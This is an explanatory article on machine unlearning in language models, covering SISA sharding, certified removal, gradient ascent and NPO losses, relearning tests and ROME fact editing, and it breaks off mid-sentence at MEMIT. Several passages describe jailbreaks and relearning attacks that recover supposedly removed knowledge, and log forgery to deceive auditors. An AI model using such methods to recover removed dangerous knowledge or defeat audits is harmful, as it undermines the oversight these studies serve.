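# Machine unlearning of whole bodies of knowledge, styles and social contexts

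## What it means for a trained model to unlearn

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to remove something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. The target can range from one person's telephone number to a virologist's working knowledge. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed machine unlearning under that name in 2015, but a forerunner for an older type of classifier, called "decremental learning", is more than two decades old. Most of the work is recent. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) counted 810 papers on the subject up to December 2024, 428 of them from that year.

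A language model is, in effect, a very large formula that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. During training, a program feeds in a passage and compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is near zero if that probability was close to one and large if it was close to zero. The program then uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this process, called gradient descent, over the whole of the training text.

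Suppose the training data contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", an example from Bogen and colleagues. Training on that sentence slightly changes a great many weights, and training on every other sentence changes the same weights. Those that make the digits likely after Susan's name also help the model predict other phone numbers, other names and English in general. The developer can find and delete the sentence in the training data, but the weights contain no separate entry for it. Subtracting the original change doesn't work either, because every later change depended on the ones before it.

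### Why people ask for removal

The demand for unlearning came first from data protection law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions to this right, including freedom of expression, legal claims and historical research. Whether the right covers a model's weights, and not only the files used to train it, is still disputed. Even so, an authority that finds a developer used personal data unlawfully might order the developer to erase the dataset or retrain the model, according to *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, the law firm CMS's digest of an opinion by the European Data Protection Board.

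Copyright is another motive for unlearning. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). A third motive is safety. Developers usually train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get past this training. Deeb and Roger (2024) argue in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that removing the dangerous knowledge would solve this problem, since even a successful jailbreak could not retrieve it.

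These parties don't all want the same thing, so a method can satisfy one and be useless to another. Someone who objects that a company trained on their data without consent may not care what the model outputs, while a biosecurity official cares a great deal about outputs and hardly at all about which documents the model was trained on.

### Four operations on one telephone number

Researchers state an unlearning request in terms of sets, with $D$ as the training data. The forget set, $D_f$, holds the examples or facts the model is supposed to unlearn. The retain set, $D_r$, is formally everything else, but in practice it is usually a sample that the developer uses to check, or to enforce, that other knowledge survives. Researchers judge unlearning against the retrained reference model, which is what the same training procedure would produce from the start without the forget set. The unlearned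 model should end up as if Susan's sentence had never been in the training data.

Exact unlearning meets that standard in full. The simplest way is to delete the sentence and train again. Any other procedure qualifies if its result has the same distribution as retraining, meaning that every possible outcome is exactly as likely. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data give different weights. A developer who has split the data into shards beforehand, with a separate small model for each, can get this guarantee by retraining only the model for the shard that held Susan's number. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge this rarely practical for large language models, since it needs a special training set-up and a lot of storage, and it can't be applied to a model that was already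 trained without it.

Approximate unlearning changes the finished weights, usually through brief further training, to bring the model close to the retrained reference model. For Susan, the aim is to lower the probability of 555-123-4567 after her name to what it would have been if the sentence had not been in the training data. That probability is above zero because a model that has seen many telephone numbers can produce this one by chance.

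Model editing aims to make a model give a specific new answer. The developer makes a targeted change to a few weights (rank-one editing, for example, alters a single weight matrix), and the model then gives Susan's number as 555-000-0000. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes editing from unlearning by goal, since an edit has a predefined result, whereas unlearning need not replace what it removes. An edited model may well still encode the old number somewhere.

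With suppression, the model stops stating the number while its weights still encode it. Further training might teach it to reply "I don't know" to questions about Susan. An operator can get a similar effect without changing the model by filtering its answers, but the filter then needs its own record of the number.

Approximate unlearning and suppression can look identical from the outside. In both cases, a developer runs some extra training, and afterwards the model doesn't give Susan's number. Bogen and colleagues classify most methods for generative models as suppression, whatever their inventors call them, because these methods aim to make an output less likely and offer no guarantee about the weights.

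### How close to retraining is close enough

Exact unlearning is all or nothing. Theorists also have a graded version, which borrows its mathematics from differential privacy, a way of limiting how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Let $X = U(A(D), D, D_f)$ be the model after unlearning. Let $Y = U(A(D_r), D_r, \varnothing)$ be the comparison: a model that never saw the forget set, put through the same procedure with an empty request, so that any noise the procedure adds is present on both sides. Then $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $W$ of possible models,

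$$\Pr[X \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[Y \in W] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[Y \in W] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[X \in W] + \delta.$$

For any property a finished model might have, such as giving Susan's number a probability above one in a thousand, the unlearned model and the comparison model must have nearly the same chance of having it. The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two chances. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, neither can exceed the other by more than about 10.5%, apart from $\delta$, a small extra allowance that might be one in a million. When both are zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning. There are two inequalities because an absence can also show that something was removed, as when a model never produces Susan's number but an untouched model occasionally would.

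*Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) states the definition in this form and pairs it with a measure called "deletion capacity", the number of examples an algorithm can unlearn before its accuracy drops by more than a set amount. Recent work still uses the same notion of indistinguishability, for instance *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026).

For large language models, this definition is mostly an ideal. Some of the provable methods need the second derivatives of the loss, a table whose size is the square of the number of weights, which nobody can compute for billions of weights. Checking the definition by experiment would mean retraining the model many times. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference at this scale, and settle for the looser goal that the model should no longer reproduce the forget set and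 should keep everything else.

Small artificial benchmarks make it practical to compare an unlearned model with one that was never trained on the material. The best known is TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers teach a model about all 200 by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, and then try to make it unlearn some of them. They can create the comparison model by fine-tuning another copy of the original model without those authors, which takes little compute.

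### Training losses that lower a sentence's probability

Most approximate methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$. Here $x$ is "Susan's phone number is" and $y$ is the digits. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over a set of examples. Gradient ascent, the oldest of these methods for language models, takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set and flips its sign:

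$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Minimising this drives down the probability of Susan's number. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss keeps improving as the number goes from unlikely to one in a million to one in a trillion. The push on the score behind the right answer is proportional to one minus the answer's probability, so it is weak while the model is sure of the number and close to full strength once the number is practically gone. The same weights produce the rest of the model's language, so that is damaged too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse: the model's general performance falls to nothing and its output turns to gibberish. On the smallest TOFU task, unlearning 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model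 at its sixth step and then got rapidly worse. Stopping at the right step would help, but the researchers found no pattern that would let a developer predict it.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for damage to the retain set:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is "gradient difference", and $\alpha$ sets how much the retained sentences count. The first term lowers the probability of Susan's number as before, while the second raises the probability of the retained sentences. A common variant penalises any departure from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Either way, the penalty protects what is in the retain set and whatever depends on the same weights. The first term still has no lower bound, and in the TOFU experiments the penalised version also collapsed.

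Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, changes the forgetting term itself. It comes from a method for teaching models human preferences with pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

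Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning (in spite of the name, it is not the retrained reference model) and $\beta$ is a positive setting. As the probability of Susan's number falls towards zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. The step for each example is the gradient ascent step multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

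At the start the two probabilities are equal and $w = 1$, so NPO begins as plain gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier falls to about 0.18 once the number is a tenth as likely as it was, and to about 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. Sentences the model has already unlearned therefore have little further effect on the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this reduction disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent again. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

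NPO combined with a retain penalty was also the only method they tried that could unlearn 10% of the TOFU authors, keep the model useful, and produce answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from those of the retrained model. With some tuning, it managed 50% and even 90%. *BLADE* (2026) used a language model to score methods on forgetting and usefulness combined. On the 1% task, NPO scored 0.64 out of 1, ahead of gradient ascent (0.59) and gradient difference (0.49), but the paper's new method, also called BLADE, scored 0.97.

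### Asking directly, asking indirectly, and retraining

Those scores come from asking the model questions. The simplest test is a direct question in much the same form as the forget set, such as "What is Susan's phone number?" Tests of dangerous knowledge often use multiple-choice questions. A right answer shows that unlearning failed, but a wrong answer shows little, since suppression would produce it too.

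A tester can also ask for the same fact indirectly, by rewording the question, asking it in another language, asking whose number 555-123-4567 is, or opening with a jailbreak. If the model still gives the fact, that is under-forgetting. In late 2026, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts ran a controlled study of this kind. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, reports that unlearning could look successful on standard tests but much less so once the researchers changed the questions and prompted strategically. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) puts the recovery rate at up to 84.3% of tests, which is the worst case rather than the usual one.

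Passing indirect tests isn't enough either. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a model whose score on the forgotten material fell from 78.9 to about zero under gradient ascent. Reworded prompts, a jailbreak and five worked examples from the forget set each left the score at or below 0.03. The material appeared to be gone in these tests, which only questioned the model, but briefly training the model again raised the score to 78.2.

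This is a relearning test, and it needs a control, because any model trained on Susan's number will output it, whether or not the model had learned it before. The test should check whether the unlearned model recovers the target when a model that never learned it would not. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) builds this into the set-up by using harmless text with no overlap with the target for the further training. Ideally, this text would not produce the target in a retrained model. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers unlearned the name "Hermione Granger", but further training on passages about other characters, none containing her name, brought it back.

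Deeb and Roger designed a stricter version, based on a definition of unlearning for single facts. Suppose the fact is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning procedure has removed the answer only if the resulting weights would look no different had the other year been correct. In information theory terms, the weights and the answer share no information. To estimate this, they collect independent facts, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. They unlearn all of these facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining cannot have taught the model those answers, so if they return, they were still in the weights after unlearning.

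After retraining on 628 facts, the unlearned models were tested on the other 157 and regained at least 88% of the accuracy the original model had after the same retraining. This held for every method tested on knowledge from pretraining (the original bulk training), including gradient difference, as long as unlearning had reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. A model with none of the knowledge left would still score above zero by guessing on multiple-choice questions, but the original models had done well on them, so guessing can't plausibly account for 88%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same split, with four fifths of the facts for retraining and one fifth for testing.

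Deeb and Roger also suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to unlearn robustly than facts from pretraining. Models learn about all of TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning, so good TOFU scores, including NPO's, may overstate how well the methods work. Even on TOFU, BLADE does worse, despite its 0.97, when researchers train the model for one more pass over the forget set. If relearning recovers a fact, the fact was still in the weights, but a failure to recover it may only mean that the attack was too weak.

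### From a record to a social context

Susan's number is a very easy target because it appears in one sentence, and everyone agrees which one. Bogen and colleagues call this observed information, and contrast it with latent information, which appears in no document but follows from several. If one text says Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday and another says Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Deleting Susan's number doesn't prevent that inference. They also describe higher-order concepts, which go beyond such simple deductions and include Spiderman, Cubism, toxicity and mathematical reasoning.

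Requests for unlearning now cover this whole range. The next step up from a named record is a single fact, which may appear in any number of unlisted documents. A fictional world consists of many connected facts. A field of expertise also includes skills, and it shares much of its content with harmless subjects. School chemistry, for example, is enough to work out the formulas of some toxic molecules. A novelist's style isn't stated in any sentence of a novel, and a painter's style isn't stated in any part of a painting. Social prejudice and knowledge of everything after a given date are even more diffuse.

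According to Qiu and colleagues, the standard way to handle a broad target is to reduce it to a narrow one by collecting or generating texts about it and treating them as the forget set. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed to the model's knowledge of the target. The image generator CommonCanvas, for instance, was trained only on openly licensed pictures, which excluded Disney's own images of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

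Unlearning a social context poses a different kind of difficulty. A social context is the facts, attitudes, manners of speech and assumptions of a group, place or period, spread thinly through much of the training text. For domestic service in an English country house around 1900, it includes facts such as wages and job titles, but also how a footman addressed a guest, what a cook could take for granted about a scullery maid, and which remarks counted as insolent. Traces of these appear in memoirs, detective stories, recipes and modern television scripts, mostly in passing.

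TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers, but no one could write a complete list of what there is to know about the country house. There is also no agreed boundary, and two careful historians would disagree about whether a 2010 costume drama or the word "ma'am" belongs in the forget set. Each choice defines a different retrained reference model, so there is no single standard for judging success. Deeb and Roger's test also works less well here, because it relies on facts that don't help a model guess one another, and the parts of a social context usually do. A model retrained on half of the servants' manners may work out the other half, whether or not its weights had kept them.

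## Deleting named records by retraining part of the model

The main obstacle to exact unlearning of a record like Susan's telephone number is the computation needed to retrain the whole model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces that computation by limiting in advance how much of the training one record can affect.

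### SISA step by step

Suppose a shop trains a classifier on the purchase histories of 250,000 customers, one of whom is Susan. The procedure below uses 20 shards and 50 slices, as Bourtoule and colleagues did in their main experiments.

1. The shop shuffles the records and splits them into 20 shards of 12,500, with each record in one shard only.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no updates, so Susan's record can affect only one of them.
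3. It divides each shard into 50 slices of 250 records. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves the weights (a checkpoint), then trains on the first two slices and saves again, and so on up to all 50.
4. To classify a new case, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote. The vote involves no training data, so there is nothing in it to unlearn.

If Susan asks for deletion and her record is in slice 30 of shard 7, the shop deletes the record, loads the checkpoint from just before slice 30, and repeats the rest of that shard's training. The other 19 models stay as they are. The result has the same distribution as if the shop had run the whole procedure without her record.

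Sharding cuts the work for one request by a factor of 20. Slicing saves much less, at most a factor of 1.5 on average, because the late stages train on nearly the whole shard and take the longest. It also requires storing 1,000 checkpoints, which take up little space for a small classifier but a lot for a large language model. The guarantee holds only if requests don't depend on the models the shop has published. Customers who ask for deletion because of what a model predicted about them break that condition. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) restores a guarantee for such cases by drawing the shards independently of one another.

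On the purchase data, SISA handled 8 deletion requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On photographs of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster. The share of photographs with the right category among the model's five best guesses also fell by 19.45 percentage points. ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per category, so each shard contained only about 64 from each category.

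Bourtoule and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by starting each shard's model from one already trained on public data. With 10 shards, the gap on a different set of photographs shrank to less than one point by the same measure. But SISA can then delete only the records added afterwards, since the public data has already shaped every shard's model.

### Exact methods for large models

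Exact methods for language models mostly work within this limit. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) still treats full retraining as computationally prohibitive for modern language models. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) adapts SISA to fine-tuning and assumes that no one will ask to delete anything from the pretraining data. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) fine-tunes a separate copy of a model for each source of data, such as a client or a collection of documents, and merges up to 2,500 copies into one. Deleting a source means merging again without its copy, which took up to 250 times less compute than with other merging methods.

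Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, kept a single model and recorded its training in enough detail to repeat it exactly, including the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete some examples, the system goes back to the last checkpoint before the first of them and replays the run with blanks in their place. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, every weight matched the result of a separate run that had also left those examples out. Deleting a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run, which took 3,183. Replay has to start before the earliest deleted example, so with $m$ examples scattered at random it repeats about $m/(m+1)$ of the run, which is half for one example and 95% for twenty. The recorded run was a short continuation of training on a finished model, so the method can't delete anything from the original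 pretraining, which nobody recorded in this way.

Exact unlearning doesn't protect the deleted text from someone who kept the old model. Wu and Pang (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used the old model's predictions to steer the retrained one, and extracted information about the deleted data from the difference between the two. A developer who has released a model's weights can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

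### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, tried to avoid retraining even one shard. Their standard, certified removal, is nearly the same as $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning. They met it for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The training loss is

$$L(w; D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w^{\top}x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

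where $\ell$ is the penalty for one record and the $\lambda$ term discourages large weights. If $\ell$ is convex, this loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, $w^*$, and training finds it.

At $w^*$ the slopes contributed by all the records cancel out. Call Susan's contribution $\Delta$, including her share of the $\lambda$ term. Without her record, the remaining slope at $w^*$ is $-\Delta$, so the lowest point has moved. The update estimates where it went:

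$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Here $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining records, which describes how sharply the bowl curves. This is one step of Newton's method, which lands on the lowest point exactly if the loss is quadratic, as it is in least-squares regression. In other cases it lands close by, and the slope left over is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2 (n-1)},$$

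where $C$ limits the slope any one record can contribute and $\gamma$ limits how quickly the curvature changes. The direction of the leftover slope could still reveal something about Susan, so the developer adds a random term to the loss during the original training to hide it. Every deletion uses up some of this cover, and once it runs out, the developer has to retrain.

In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, a removal took 0.04 seconds and retraining took 15.6 seconds. In Guo and colleagues' classifier of photographed scenes, supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The classifier was a linear model on top of a large network trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate covered only the linear part. Guo and colleagues treated the Instagram images as public data that no one would ask to remove.

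The proof doesn't carry over to the large network. Its loss has many low points, and training without Susan's record could end at a different one, which a single step from $w^*$ cannot find. In some directions the loss may be flat or curve downwards, and there a Newton step can land far from the right place or increase the loss. Training usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, and nobody has usable values of $C$ and $\gamma$ for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The table $H$ is also too large to compute for such a model. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as unsupported.

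Later researchers have removed some of these assumptions. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes adding a constant to the diagonal of $H$ so that the step is always well defined. Other methods fine-tune with added noise, but according to *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), some of the earlier ones set the noise using a smoothness constant that is hard to compute for a modern network. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that newer noisy methods avoid that requirement, though non-convexity remains a key barrier. The second-order line of work that Guo and colleagues began has stayed closer to its original setting, and the worked example in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) is still regression with a linear model.

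### What an auditor can check

A guarantee about a procedure helps Susan only if someone can confirm that the developer followed it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting the finished model can't confirm this, because the same weights can come from different data. Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average.

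A dishonest developer could exploit this. Suppose an auditor asks for a training log that records the weights at each step and the batch of data used to update them. For every step that used Susan's record, the developer searches for a batch without her that would have changed the weights in nearly the same way, and writes that batch into the log instead. Each step still passes the audit because auditors must allow a small tolerance for rounding errors. The log then shows that the model never used Susan's record, even though the developer has not changed the weights. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. By picking the best of many random batches of 1,000 images, they reproduced single steps with an error of about one in a million. They also proved that, for any tolerance above zero, such forgeries exist if the developer can choose the batch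 size and keep collecting data. They conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the algorithm it ran.

Two later papers dispute how practical the forgery is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing attacks don't match the gradients closely enough, so a verifier who repeats the logged steps can easily detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proved that, under certain conditions on the data, a random search has a vanishingly small chance of finding a forgery, although deliberately engineered data might still work. These results make training logs more trustworthy than Thudi and colleagues feared, but they don't make it possible to verify unlearning from the final weights alone, because the verifier in both cases needs the log. *zkUnlearner* (2025) extends verification of the procedure with zero-knowledge proofs, a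 cryptographic technique that would let a developer prove it carried out the unlearning computation without revealing the data.

This doesn't weaken the case for using relearning tests on dangerous knowledge, because those tests measure what others can extract from the weights rather than which records the developer used.

### A target spread over many documents

SISA saves work because one record sits in one shard. Suppose instead that the target is in $k$ documents, which the developer has assigned to $S$ shards at random. The chance that a given document misses a given shard is $1 - 1/S$, and the chance that all $k$ miss it is $(1-1/S)^k$. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

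$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right).$$

With 20 shards, the developer would retrain 1 shard to delete one document, and on average about 8 to delete ten and about 19.9 to delete a hundred. The formula assumes that every document is equally likely to land in any shard, that each document appears in only one shard, and that the developer handles all the deletions in one batch. Handling them one at a time would require more retraining.

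The same formula explains most of the spread in SISA's measured speed-ups. The 8, 18 and 39 requests would have hit about 7, 12 and 17 of the 20 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage disappears at around three requests per shard, when the formula predicts that 19 of the 20 shards will be hit. More shards would help, but deleting a hundred documents while retraining only a tenth of the shards would take about 950 shards, and accuracy already dropped by more than five points beyond 20, even on simple tasks. The social context of the English country house runs through far more than a hundred documents, so removing it exactly would mean retraining the whole model.

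One way to reduce retraining is to sort the documents in advance so that those likely to be deleted together are in the same shard. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version of this with three imaginary countries, one of which had a tenth of the records but much higher deletion rates. Grouping the likely deletions reduced retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. They warned that people whom a model treats unfairly may be among the most likely to ask for deletion, and that grouping their data could make the model's predictions even less fair.

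In *FlexOlmo* (2025), a modern form of grouping for language models, each data owner trains a separate part of the network, called an expert, on its own closed dataset, and an operator can later leave any expert out without retraining. Adding such experts to one trained on public data improved results by 41% on average, so leaving them out can substantially reduce performance. The method suits a newspaper's archive, which has an owner and a clear boundary, better than a social context, which has neither. The developer would also have to foresee the request to remove that context before training. A detective story with a footman in it also belongs with crime fiction, with the 1930s and with its author's other books, and grouping texts for one of these requests scatters the texts relevant to the others across shards. If the developer put every country-house text in one SISA shard, the only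 model that had learned much about footmen would have one vote in twenty.

All of this assumes that someone has already found the documents. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact or an ability may come from records nobody knows about. If a search for country-house documents found 9,000 and missed 1,000, a model produced by exact retraining would still learn about the country house from the 1,000. Developers who filter dangerous biology out of training data face the same sorting problem, while those who train only on old text can sort by date.

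## Removing single facts about a place, a person or an event

The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris appears in far too many guidebooks, novels, news reports and photo captions for a developer to find and delete them all. The alternative is to look for the fact in the model's weights. Training spreads every sentence over a great many weights, but a line of research that began in 2022 found that a model's recall of a single fact depends heavily on a fairly small part of the network, and that changing one matrix there can change what the model recalls.

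### Finding where a model recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wrote each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Eiffel Tower", "stands in" and "Paris". They worked mainly with the language models GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion).

Both models are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

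Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on the same prompt to see which hidden states matter for a fact. They call this procedure causal tracing.

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. The expected answer is Seattle.
2. They ran the prompt again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model could no longer tell what the sentence was about, and the probability of Seattle fell.
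3. They repeated the noisy run but put back a single hidden state from the clean run. If the probability of Seattle recovered, that state carried information the model needed.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this came from the MLPs, whose contribution at that token peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later moves this information to the end of the prompt.

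### The rank-one edit

Causal tracing shows only that these MLPs take part in recall. To test whether they store the fact, Meng and colleagues tried to rewrite it there with a method called rank-one model editing (ROME).

An MLP ends with a matrix $W$, which takes in a vector $k$ and gives out $Wk$. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table, with a key $k$ that stands for the subject and a value $Wk$ that holds what the model knows about it. Let $K$ be a matrix of existing keys and $V$ their values, so that $WK \approx V$. Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome requires a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns a new value $v_*$ for the tower's key $k_*$ and otherwise changes as little as possible:

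$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}.$$

The edit takes three steps.

1. To find the key, ROME puts 50 short random strings of text in front of "Eiffel Tower", runs the model on each, and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the last token of the name.
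2. To find the value, it searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome" when it takes the place of the MLP's normal output. A penalty discourages changes to the way the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower. No weights change during this step.
3. It computes the formula and adds the result to $W$.

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the denominator of $\Lambda$ cancels. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is large only if $k$ resembles $k_*$. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. $C$ is large along directions that other subjects use heavily, so multiplying by its inverse makes the edit smaller along those directions. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so it can change outputs along only one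 direction.

After the edit, GPT-J gave answers that fit a tower in Rome, even when the questions were worded very differently from the sentence used for the edit. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe asking the model about travel to the tower from Berlin and about nearby sights, and it suggested places in Rome. They take this as evidence that the edit changed the model's knowledge of the tower rather than just making it repeat a sentence.

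They also built a larger test, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements. Each comes with rewordings and with prompts about neighbouring subjects that the edit should leave alone, such as other sights in Paris. Across 2,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 99.9% of cases with the original wording and 99.1% of reworded ones. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer was more likely than the false one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same statements scored almost as well on rewordings (96.6%), but only 10.3% on neighbouring subjects. These scores only compare the likelihood of two answers, so a model can pass without ever giving the new one.

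ROME replaces a fact with a false one, which is a drawback for someone who wants the fact removed. The edit also leads to other false claims. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text that credited him with inventing the first vaccine and made the surgeon Joseph Lister his colleague. They warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims that are probably wrong.

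### Reversed facts, implied facts and repeated edits

ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model may therefore still answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked for the best-known landmark in Paris.

Another problem is updating the facts that follow from an edit. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then it is in Italy, and something else is the tallest structure in Paris. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested consequences of this kind and found that facts implied by an edit often stay unchanged. The formula suggests one reason, which is that the edit takes effect when the model reads something whose key resembles $k_*$, the key for the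 tower's name. The edit can help with a question about travelling to the Eiffel Tower, but a question about the tallest structure in Paris never produces that key.

When the goal is to erase a fact, an unchanged implication is worse than an inconsistency because it can reveal the original fact. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that facts a developer assumes the model has forgotten may persist through correlated information.

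Repeated edits interfere with one another. Suppose a developer edits the Eiffel Tower, with key $k_1$ and value $v_1$, and then edits Big Ben, with key $k_2$ and change $\Lambda_2$. The value stored for the Eiffel Tower becomes

$$v_1 + \Lambda_2\,(C^{-1}k_2)^{\top}k_1,$$

which equals $v_1$ only if the last product is zero. Two famous towers probably have similar keys, so it won't be. Nothing in the formula protects earlier edits, since $C$ comes from a sample of Wikipedia and takes no account of them. Each new edit also shifts the values of every subject the developer never meant to touch. A few such shifts hardly matter, but over a long series they can accumulate until earlier edits fail and the model's general performance suffers.

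The same group's next method, MEMIT (from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*), scales to thousands of facts by fitting them all together. Put the new keys side by side in a matrix $K_*$ and the new values in $V_*$. Minimising the total error over old and new facts then gives

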